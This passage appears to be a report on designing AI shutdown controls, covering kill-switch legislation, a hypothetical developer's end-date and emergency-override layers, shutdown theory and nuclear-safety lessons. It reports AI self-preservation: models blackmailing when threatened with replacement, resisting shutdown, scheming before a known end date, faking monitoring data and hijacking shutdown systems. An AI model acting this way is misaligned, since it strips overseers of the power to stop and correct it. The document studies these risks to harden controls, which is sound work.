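Other bills are at an early stage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, saying that people must stay in control of complex AI. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Under all of these proposals, developers would still decide whether to set an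 end date, unless lawmakers added a requirement.

### Whether the government should control the stop

The best reason for government control is that a developer loses money whenever it stops its own model. The developer may also underestimate a danger it created, as OpenAI's staff did in June. A government can act for people outside the company and, unlike any single company, can order a cloud provider or another developer to stop. It doesn't necessarily need to go to court first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash in 2019, before investigators had established the cause.

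But the aviation regulator already had clear legal powers and decades of experience with aircraft. The June order relied on a law written for exports, and the government gave little public evidence. A government with a general power to stop AI could use it to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified.

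Broad orders can also harm people who did nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a similar one. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In ITPro's survey, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says a sudden AI shutdown could disrupt businesses if officials trigger it too readily or without clear standards. Smaller firms that rely on one model would struggle most.

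A government is also badly placed to respond in the first few minutes, because officials have to learn of the danger, agree that it is serious and contact the developer. An engineer beside the button can act immediately. The government should therefore be able to order a stop, but it should not have sole control over stopping the model or be able to prevent the developer from doing so.

An emergency order should also expire unless officials renew it with evidence. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue some emergency orders by itself for up to sixty days. An AI law could copy this limit and require each order to include the conditions for restarting the model. When an order ends, the model should stay off until the developer's own staff approve a restart.

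### When a stopped model may run again

The 737 MAX returned to service only after Boeing had changed its software and pilots had new training. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, about 20 months after ordering it. The agency had set no return date and didn't wait for every accident investigation to finish, but it required specified corrections to each aircraft before that aircraft flew again. This is a good model for restarting AI, because a deadline would put pressure on investigators and a complete explanation could take years.

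Somebody also has to look after the system while it is stopped. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters put out a fire in the lead locomotive and, following railway instructions, left its engine off. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, they slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada and the United States then tightened the rules for securing unattended trains.

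A stopped model can leave working passwords, scheduled tasks and hidden files on other machines. For example, agents left key material in Artifactory, and other agents found and used it six days later. The hypothetical developer should therefore put one person in charge of the stopped system to cancel credentials, find unfinished tasks and preserve the evidence.

No published standard assigns the three powers for a design like this one, so the following arrangement is a proposal.

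| Power | Who may use it | What they need | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip the override | Anyone on duty at either site, acting alone | Reasonable suspicion of serious danger | A serious automatic alarm stops the model after ten minutes |
| Extend the end date | The two independent reviewers | Fresh safety tests and a full incident record | The version stops on its end date |
| Permit a restart | The head of security and an outside assessor, together | A likely cause, a tested fix and new credentials | The model stays off |

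The head of security and the assessor would each hold one key to the breaker locks at both sites, and neither would vote on extensions. Like anyone else on duty, they could press the emergency stop button. The developer should promise not to punish anyone who makes an honest mistake in pressing it, because an employee who fears for their job will probably wait for somebody else to act.

For a serious alarm, the monitor would immediately pause the model through the ordinary software and page the staff. A separate timer would trip the physical override after ten minutes unless two people cancelled the timer. Ten minutes is an assumption, chosen to be shorter than the 13 minutes it could take to copy the weights. The monitor's connection could trip the override but not reset it, so an attacker who took over the monitor could cause a false stop or suppress an alarm, but couldn't cancel a stop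 that someone had already ordered.

An accidental press shouldn't require weeks of investigation. If a camera showed a cleaner leaning on the button and the records showed no alarm, the two approvers could agree to restart the model within an hour or two. They would still have to inspect the racks and check for recent changes first, since a real attack might have begun the same morning.

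## How a model may respond to each layer

The permits, the red buttons and the rules about who may use them would work well on a system that never tries to interfere with them. Most software never does, but an agent that pursues goals might, since it can't reach a goal once somebody has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers often say that such agents want or prefer things, which need only mean that they act as if they do.

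The two layers might affect a goal-directed agent differently. The agent can know the end date from the first day, but it can't know when someone will trip the emergency stop. Most of the theory is about off switches, so applying it to a date fixed in advance takes some inference.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what a person values but isn't certain what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth, and switching off is worth zero.

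Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will stop the action if it is bad and allow it otherwise. The robot therefore benefits from a working off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

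This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $10 \times (0.6 - e)$, which beats acting immediately only if $e$ is below 40%. A robot that was 90% sure the action was good would wait only if the person erred less than 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because it would then be much less useful.

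The paper contrasts a person's decision with a lightning strike, which stops the robot whether or not its action is good. An end date is more like the lightning strike. In the example, a robot that let the date stop it would get 0, while one that got around the date and acted would expect 2. So the same robot could have reason both to keep the override working and to avoid the end date.

The comparison with lightning isn't exact, though. People set an end date because they know they may miss a danger, and a robot that cared about their wishes could treat the date as evidence of them. If people refused to extend the date on day 150, that would be stronger evidence, because their decision would reflect new tests.

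The game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn what the person values only from the person's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side know things that the other doesn't. It finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, so explaining the end date to a model wouldn't necessarily make it more cooperative.

### The shutdown problem

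The robot in the off-switch game aims to serve the person, but in *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that may have other aims. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects the two approaches by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person.

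In Thornley's basic case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the chance of a press. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected values are then 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If the values were swapped, it would try to cause one. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no reason to interfere.

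Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion without assigning numerical values to the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes more.
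- It doesn't mind if a gamble swaps one outcome for another that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about the results of manipulating the button, but not about the manipulation itself.

The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference between staying on and shutting down. According to the third, a sufficiently patient agent will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will accept larger losses. In the example above, preventing the press is worth 2.4 more than leaving the button alone. If the press is 100 days away, an agent that discounts the future by 1% a day would accept a loss of up to about 0.9 today to prevent it, while one that discounts by 0.1% a day would accept up to about 2.2. An end date is like a press that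 is almost certain to come on a known day, so it gives a patient agent plenty of time to prepare.

Thorstad objects that the basic case leaves out the request to shut down. An agent that receives one learns that people have seen a danger, and if it cares about their wishes, it may prefer to comply even if it would otherwise have carried on. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. Thorstad thinks a separate argument is needed to show that an agent would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. His objection applies better to the override than to the end date, because day 180 can arrive without any new warning.

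Some researchers also argue that most possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that this is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick goals at random, although they can't be sure which ones a model has learned.

One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between a short game and a long one, but still collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. An agent like this would have little reason to resist either layer. Thorstad objects that it also gives up benefits that take longer to achieve. That loss should matter less for a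 model the developer plans to retire on a fixed date, but nobody yet knows whether results from a coin game carry over to a commercial model.

### Why a known end might make a model act sooner

Two traders who deal with each other every week have a reason to be honest, because cheating would cost them future business. If both know which deal is last, that reason disappears for that deal. If each then expects the other to cheat in the last deal, they have nothing to protect in the one before, and the same reasoning works back to the first deal. When neither knows which deal will be last, they always have some future business to protect.

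A similar argument might apply to a model with an end date. It assumes that the model has a goal it can pursue only while it runs, that misconduct could serve this goal, and that the main thing holding the model back is the risk of an early stop. Let $G$ be what the model gains from misconduct even if people catch it, $p$ the chance that they catch it and trip the override, and $v$ the value to the model of each remaining day. On day $t$, misconduct is worthwhile for the model if

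$$G > p \times v \times (180 - t).$$

If $G$ is 5, $p$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 1, misconduct becomes worthwhile when fewer than ten days remain, so the override deters the model least just before the end date. The end date could therefore weaken the override even when both work perfectly, though this is an inference from simple game theory, not a finding about real models.

A model that expects a more capable successor might also try to act before the successor overtakes it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that this depends on what each model values. If the two shared a goal, the older model could help the newer one escape human control instead of making its own attempt. It would then have less reason to hurry but would be no less dangerous, especially if the developer used it to write code for its successor.

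One objection to the argument from a known end is that the model may not have any goal that lasts beyond its current task. An instance that answers one question and keeps no memory has little reason to plan for day 180. The argument applies better to an agent that runs for weeks and keeps notes about its work.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational AI would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of succeeding, and applies the same reasoning to interfering with shutdown. A permit system that the model can't influence would therefore remove much of the incentive to try to outlast the end date, but not the incentive to do something harmful before then.

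Keeping the weights lowers the stakes further for the model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which, under some conditions, a robot keeps a pause button working but not a button that would destroy it. However, keeping the weights may not reassure a model that expects to stay in storage forever. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers making deals with early misaligned AIs to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones later. Such a deal could give the outgoing model a reason to cooperate up to its last day, if it believed the developer would keep its promise.

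The chance of an extension gives the model another reason to behave well, at least until the reviewers decide on day 150. But appearing safe would earn the extension just as effectively as being safe. The 240-day limit also means that the last day is known again after the second extension, since good conduct can't earn a third.

### Experiments on replacement and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would act against a company that planned to replace them. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the study's main points. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. In some scenarios the model faced replacement by an updated version, and in others its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows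 the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that either condition alone, or both together, could trigger misconduct.

In at least some runs, models from every developer tested took harmful action when nothing else would protect their goal or prevent their replacement. Sluijs, who summarises the study on a personal website, gives blackmail rates from 100 runs per model in which the models faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest of these rates, at 12%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 79%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each reached 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 both reached 96%. Because both conditions were present, these rates don't show how much the threat of replacement contributed. The models date from 2025, and the later experiments below use different scenarios, so it is unclear how newer models would behave in the original one.

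Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. So telling a model that it will be replaced doesn't always make it resist, and can even help by explaining why people want it to stop.

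*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) casts a model as either the system a company may retire or the candidate to replace it, and asks whether the company should switch. If a model favours whichever system it plays, its advice on whether to extend its own run deserves little weight. But the test only covers advice, so a biased answer doesn't show that the model would act to stay on.

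Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of 2026 models in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of partly finished software tasks and recorded how each model replied. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the average rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three collections of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any collection. Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, often because they prioritised unfinished work.

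Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check, including some with false requests hidden in files or data that the models read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without check | Stopped for a false request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
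| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a false one. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests when it could not check the sender and none when it could, so much of its apparent resistance may have been caution about who sent them.

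None of these experiments gives a model its end date weeks ahead and then tracks its behavior as the date approaches. *ShutdownMod* includes a "scheduled shutdown" request, but it calls for an immediate stop. The closest thing to a deadline is a request to stop because the model has used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process). Without the signature check, this request produced the most non-compliance of the six kinds, 20.6% on one collection of tasks and 31.1% on the other. Some models treated the warning as a reason to finish quickly. Rushing is a much more ordinary problem than a plan to escape, but it could still leave a customer with badly tested work on day 180.

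These tests also provide less evidence about prevention. They measure a model's reply once a request has arrived, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would appear fully compliant. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test, and their scores averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two standard benchmarks. Transcripts built from real developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use, so real sessions are a better basis for the developer's own tests.

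There is far less evidence from real use than from invented scenarios. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a 2025 text in which Anthropic said it knew of no cases of this kind of misconduct in real deployments. The July 2026 intrusion grew out of a cybersecurity test, not a plan to retire a model. Reports of resistance are rare, with only two in Perez's collection. This is mildly reassuring, though a model that successfully hid its resistance wouldn't appear in any report.

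### Making shutdown the model's own goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson had explored a similar idea. The AI also has a secondary goal, to do the work people want. If the AI is too weak to reach its off switch, its best option is to do the work. If it becomes capable enough to worry people, it can reach the switch and shut itself down.

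Conitzer imagines two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could leave it and reach a simple off switch just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. A basic AI would stay in the inner sandbox and work, while a dangerously capable one would leave it and press the switch, so it would never need to attack the outer sandbox.

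Conitzer sets out four conditions that together would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the off switch.
- Developers try an AI that has reached this lower level but isn't yet dangerous, and finish testing it before they try a stronger one.
- That AI immediately presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

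He calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and progress would have to be gradual enough to give a warning. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to have the intended goal. After a shutdown, a developer might make the switch harder to reach and carry on.

An AI with the right goal could still pursue it badly. Conitzer worries that it might create other AIs to keep itself off, or make large changes in the world before shutting down. People could also come to depend on an AI in the years before it reached the switch. The proposal might work best as an addition to other safeguards, as Conitzer intends, because it could help if a model was more capable than expected.

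A model that wanted to shut down would fit awkwardly with the two layers. It would have no reason to resist the end date, but it might try to bring the date forward. If staff trip the override whenever the model seems dangerous, it has a reason to seem dangerous. Thornley's definition rules out such a model because it tries to get the shutdown button pressed. Conitzer's design reduces the problem by making the off switch easier to reach than any harmful alternative, but that switch would be a software button inside the model's environment, and the physical override would still have to work without it. Because the developer plans to keep the weights, a model that wanted to stay off might also act to prevent anyone from restarting it.

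### What the developer should assume

The hypothetical developer should assume that the model may not cooperate with either layer. This is a precaution, since most of the 2026 models usually stopped when asked. But even a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million stop requests, and the tests provide little evidence about a model that is trying to avoid a stop. The permit controllers and the breakers should therefore work without the model's cooperation. So should the ordinary software pause, by blocking requests and cancelling credentials outside the model.

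Cooperation is still worth training and testing for, because a cooperative agent can hand over its unfinished work before the power goes off. The developer should sign its stop requests and give agents a reliable way to check the signature. Otherwise, anyone who could insert a sentence into a customer's file might be able to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

Preparing for the model's final days makes more sense than trying to hide the end date from it, because the developer has to publish the date for customers and an agent with internet access could find it. From day 170, say, the developer could stop giving agents new long tasks, withdraw credentials they no longer need and have people review more of their actions. It should take the same precautions in the last ten days of any extension. The outgoing model should not help choose the evidence for its own extension, and it should not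 test or train its successor without close human review.

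## What happens when one layer fails

Either layer can fail without interference from the model. A latch may stick, or someone may leave a server off a list. The harm depends on whether the other layer still works and whether anyone discovers the fault.

### The four states

Suppose the invented model starts copying customers' files to an outside server on day 100. Staff notice three days later and press a red button. The table covers only the two layers, so it leaves out the ordinary software pause and the building's emergency power-off (EPO) button, either of which might also stop the model.

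| State | What stops the model | Time from the start of the danger | How anyone would notice the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers work | The override | 3 days, then 35 seconds | There is no fault, and meters confirm that the racks have lost power |
| Only the end date fails | The override | 3 days, then 35 seconds | Nobody would, unless the model was running again by day 180 |
| Only the override fails, because the button doesn't work | The permits, if a reviewer brings the end date forward | Up to 10 days | Meters still show current two minutes after the press |
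| Only the override fails, because nobody spots the danger | The end date | 80 days | Perhaps nobody, until investigators read the records |
| Both fail | Neither layer | No limit | A customer or victim complains |

A failed end date makes no difference on day 103. It matters for a model that nobody suspects, because on day 181 it would answer as usual and nobody would have a reason to press the button. The developer can easily check for this with a program outside both data centres that sends the retired version a request on day 181 and alerts staff if it gets an answer instead of an error. That wouldn't find a forgotten instance that no longer takes customers' requests, so someone should also check that the meters in the model's room read close to zero.

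If the button doesn't work, the permits offer a slower way to stop the model early. Either reviewer can bring the end date forward to that day. The signing devices then reject every request, and the last permit runs out within seven days, so the model would stop by day 110 instead of day 180. This use of permits is an inference from the invented design, but it has the advantage of needing none of the override's parts. The permits would also run out if the override had disconnected the network but failed to cut the power, because new permits couldn't reach the servers.

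If both layers fail, people at the site can still try the EPO button or pull the power cables from the racks. But they would have to know that something was wrong, and in July people at Hugging Face were the first to see the damage from OpenAI's agents.

The table also shows that a working layer can hide a fault in the other. If a breaker jams on day 40 and the model retires as planned on day 180, nobody discovers the jam. The next version starts in the same room with only one working layer, though the developer believes there are two. Similarly, if staff trip the override on day 170 and never restart the model, nobody finds out whether the signing devices would have refused a permit ten days later.

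### Salem, February 1983

A fault of this kind went unnoticed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. In February 1983 the plant's automatic shutdown failed twice, three days apart, and operators stopped the reactor by hand both times. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, by the operating-data office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes this as the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

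Control rods shut down a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that keep the reaction going. At Salem, an electric current held the rods above the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, each breaker had an undervoltage device, which opened the breaker when the device lost current, and a shunt coil, which opened it when the coil received current. The automatic system used only the undervoltage device, while the manual switch used both.

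There had been warnings at the plant's other reactor, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982, according to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983). On 6 January 1983, a breaker there failed to open during a real shutdown, though the reactor still shut down. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices at both reactors, but the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it had no quality review. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. In 1974, after a similar failure at another plant, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended maintenance every six months. In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, NRC (1983) reported that Salem's owner hadn't known about this advice.

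On 20 February both breakers opened normally. Two days later, operators were starting up the reactor and had reached 20% power when part of the electrical supply failed. They lost the normal lighting, a coolant pump and control of the water supply to the steam generators. The water level fell, and the automatic system signalled for a shutdown, but both breakers stayed closed. The supervisor had already seen the problem and ordered a manual shutdown at about the same time, which took effect 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. The operators were dealing with many other alarms and a problem with the manual switch, and they didn't realise that the automatic shutdown had failed.

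The plant's computer had recorded the time of each event, but staff checked the printout only for the order of events, not the time between them. The automatic signal came before the breakers opened, as it also would in a successful automatic shutdown. A manager approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

On 25 February the reactor was at 12% power when the water level in one steam generator fell too low. Both breakers again stayed closed, and operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later. This time the failure was obvious, but when NRC issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) that day, it still couldn't establish which route had stopped the reactor on 22 February. Plant staff worked it out on 26 February, after questions from NRC's inspectors led them to examine the printout more closely. By NRC's account, the reactor had run for three more days while its protection system could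 not be considered operable.

The low power level and the operators' quick response prevented any damage. The NRC calculated that if the reactor had been at full power and had lost all its main water supply, operators would have had about a minute and a half to shut it down before the pressure passed a limit for emergency cooling. The agency proposed an \$850,000 penalty. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found and fixed the underlying causes before letting the plant restart.

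An earlier safety study had estimated that a reactor like this would fail to shut down about once in 28,000 attempts. Two failures in three days would be very unlikely if they were independent, but the same worn parts caused both. Dircks attributes the sticking latches to several factors, including dirt and poor lubrication, and considers wear from frequent use the most probable cause. Each undervoltage device was tested every two months, which evidently wasn't enough to catch an intermittent fault.

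### What the two routes shared

Salem's automatic and manual routes ended at the same two breakers, and both used the undervoltage devices. The manual route worked because it also used the shunt coils. Dircks notes that regulations didn't require the coils to meet safety standards and that the plant's safety analysis didn't rely on them.

The coils wouldn't have helped if the breakers had jammed. On 2 July 1987, a breaker at the McGuire plant in North Carolina stayed closed when operators ordered a manual shutdown during a test. NRC (1988) traced this to a broken weld, which had let a roller wedge the mechanism shut. The shunt coil burned out without opening the breaker, and workers discovered the failure when they saw smoke.

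Salem's operators could also cut the current to the rods without using the breakers. They could go to a room two floors below the control room, which the NRC estimated would take about a minute, and switch off the machines that supplied the current. The EPO button has a similar role in the invented case because it cuts the power upstream of the model's breakers.

After Salem, the NRC required plants with Westinghouse reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils too, according to its *Issue 75*. Plants also had to test the different shutdown devices separately and analyse each unplanned shutdown before restarting. The separate tests are essential because, when both devices receive the automatic signal, a working coil can hide a stuck undervoltage device in every real shutdown.

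The hypothetical override has the same weakness as Salem's automatic route. The override's breakers rely on undervoltage releases, which still trip the breakers if a wire breaks but not if a latch sticks. The developer should add a shunt coil with its own battery to each breaker, and test the coil and the undervoltage release separately.

An engineer who shuts the model down a few minutes early on day 180 could hide a broken permit system, just as the supervisor's quick action at Salem hid the failed breakers. If nothing seems wrong, staff should let the final permits run out and then compare the time each server stopped with the time its permit expired.

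In an emergency, however, people should not wait to see whether an automatic stop works. Under Salem's original procedure, operators were to shut down the reactor by hand only if its power stayed high or the rods failed to drop. Dircks reports that the NRC required a new procedure, in which operators act as soon as they have a clear indication that the automatic system has signaled for a shutdown, and accepted that this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. Acting early can still hide a fault in the automatic system, so someone has to examine the recorded times before any restart.

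### How one layer can weaken the other

The layers can also disrupt each other when both are working properly. The interactions below are inferences from the invented design, because no published AI scheme joins the two layers closely enough to show them.

A power cut can stop the end date's clock. Suppose the end date were day 180 and each server counted the days itself, and staff tripped the override on day 100 and restored power two weeks later. A server that resumed its count would run until day 194, and one that restarted from zero would run until day 294. The permit scheme prevents this because the signing devices keep the date and a restarted server needs a new permit. The model can't restart if the signing devices are also down, but that is a false stop, which is much safer than losing count of the days.

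The signing devices approve requests automatically until day 180. If the power returned on day 110, a restarted server would get a new seven-day permit within seconds, even if nobody had decided that the model was safe. Tripping the override should therefore also stop the signing devices from issuing permits for that room. Only the head of security and the outside assessor, acting together, should be able to lift this hold.

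An attacker could cause a false stop by faking the message that starts the hold. The stop would take effect slowly because running servers would have about six days left on their permits, which gives staff time to notice. The hold also gives the two people who approve restarts some control over permits. To limit that control, the message should only be able to block permits, and the signing devices should still reject any permit that runs past the end date.

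The end date can also make evidence unavailable. Suppose staff trip the override on day 178, and on day 185 investigators want to rerun the model to see what went wrong. The signing devices will no longer sign, so nobody can decrypt the weights. Routine clean-up after retirement might delete the logs as well. Evidence disappeared at Salem too. Dircks reports that workers lubricated all but one of the failed undervoltage devices soon after the second failure, and then nobody could reproduce the fault. The remaining device was later damaged and unavailable for inspection. The NRC's changes after Salem included instructions for preserving evidence.

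The developer should freeze the logs, settings and encrypted weights whenever the override trips. It could also allow an investigation permit, which the head of security and the assessor would both have to approve. This permit creates a new weakness, because it lets a possibly dangerous model run after its end date. The permit should work on only one machine, with no outside connections, and expire after a few days.

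Staff may also delay the override because retirement is near. If something looks wrong on day 176, they may let the model finish its last four days to avoid interrupting customers. Four days is enough time to steal data, and if a known end date encourages misconduct, the last days are the worst time to wait. The written rules should state that a nearby end date is never a reason to delay, and the automatic ten-minute timer should work the same way on day 176 as on day 20.

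Clear instructions may help people press the stop sooner. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty minutes the first time. This is a big improvement, but it is only one case. Pressing sooner will probably cause more false stops in the final days, when agents are finishing their last tasks. That is acceptable because the fallback should be ready by then.

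Extending the end date can leave the model running without a working emergency stop. Suppose the building's managers expect the model to retire on day 180 and book electricians to remove its breakers and timers that week. On day 150, the reviewers approve another 30 days, but nobody tells the electricians. They remove the equipment as planned, and the red button no longer works while the model runs until day 210.

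The reviewers already need recent proof that the override works, but that proof could be a month old by day 180. The signing devices should therefore also require a daily signal from each room's override before they renew permits. A broken sensor could then cause a false stop, though staff would have several days to fix it. More seriously, a faulty or hacked sensor could signal that the override works when it is no longer there, so someone should inspect the equipment in person on the day an extension begins. Nobody should remove any of this equipment until the last permit has expired and the racks are off.

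### Shared causes to look for

The table lists the ways in which one weakness could defeat both of the invented developer's layers.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both layers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One administrator account can change the end date and disable the override's signals | List every account and key that affects each layer, and make sure none is on both lists |
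| Clock | A false time keeps the permits coming and stalls the override's timers | Have the override's timers count for themselves, without using network time |
| Network | A cut cable stops a button at one site from reaching the other, and also stops an order to bring the end date forward | Use separate routes, and keep people at both sites |
| Supplier | One faulty update disables both the permit controllers and the override's timers | Buy different designs from different makers |
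| Staff | The same tired or frightened team misses the danger and asks for an extension | Separate the teams, including the contractors who maintain the equipment |
| False monitoring data | Nobody sees a reason to press the button, and the reviewers see a clean record | Use measurements the model can't reach, such as network traffic recorded outside the building |
| Copies outside both layers | The model runs on machines with no permit check and no override | Limit who can decrypt the weights, and search for copies |

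Using a different supplier isn't enough by itself, because two makers can choose similar mechanisms and the same maintenance team can neglect both devices. After Salem, the NRC warned plants about problems with another type of Westinghouse breaker and with one made by General Electric. It was considering a rule requiring plants to use a different kind of breaker to cut the rods' power, and thought this would have made the manual shutdown at Salem unnecessary.

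False monitoring data is probably the hardest shared cause to remove. Falsified logs can't postpone the original end date by themselves, because that date doesn't depend on how anyone judges the model, but an extension is granted on evidence. If the model can make its record look clean, it can keep staff from pressing the button and persuade the reviewers to let it run longer. The 240-day limit is then the only part of the design that will stop it without new evidence. Colgan and colleagues add that an agent might take over the computers that would carry out a shutdown order, so the order could have no effect even if staff saw the danger and gave it.

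A layer that an attacker has defeated may appear to work until someone needs it. Perez describes Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that put a Saudi petrochemical plant into a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The hypothetical developer should therefore investigate every false stop before resetting the equipment, even when the cause looks trivial.

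The permit records and power meters would show no sign of a stolen copy. The first evidence would probably come from outside, for instance from a customer who recognised the model's style in another company's product.

### Six ways that stops fail

Perez describes six scenarios, some based on real incidents, in which a stop fails or comes too late. The last column of the table is an inference about how the two layers would apply to each scenario.

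| Scenario | Why the stop fails | What the two layers would add |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations | It acts too quickly, and completed trades are hard to undo | Very little; the override could prevent later trades |
| An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home | The child has no account, and the oven has no mechanical stop | Nothing in time |
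| An agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down a country's desalination plants | Stopping the agent doesn't restore the water supply | Either layer could stop the agent, but people would still be short of water for days |
| A system gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to cause a catastrophe | Proof of the danger may be scarce, and the system may resist | The end date needs no proof, but may come too late |
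| An assistant drifts away from its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step seems to justify a stop | The end date limits how long the drift can last |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach instead of climbing away to try again | The pilot can stop and is required to, but doesn't | The end date would eventually stop an AI system that staff had failed to stop |

The end date helps most when people have no clear signal or don't act on the one they have. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though the rules require them to abandon every one. Pilots are trained professionals whose own lives are at risk, so the developer shouldn't assume that its night staff will use the emergency stop more reliably.

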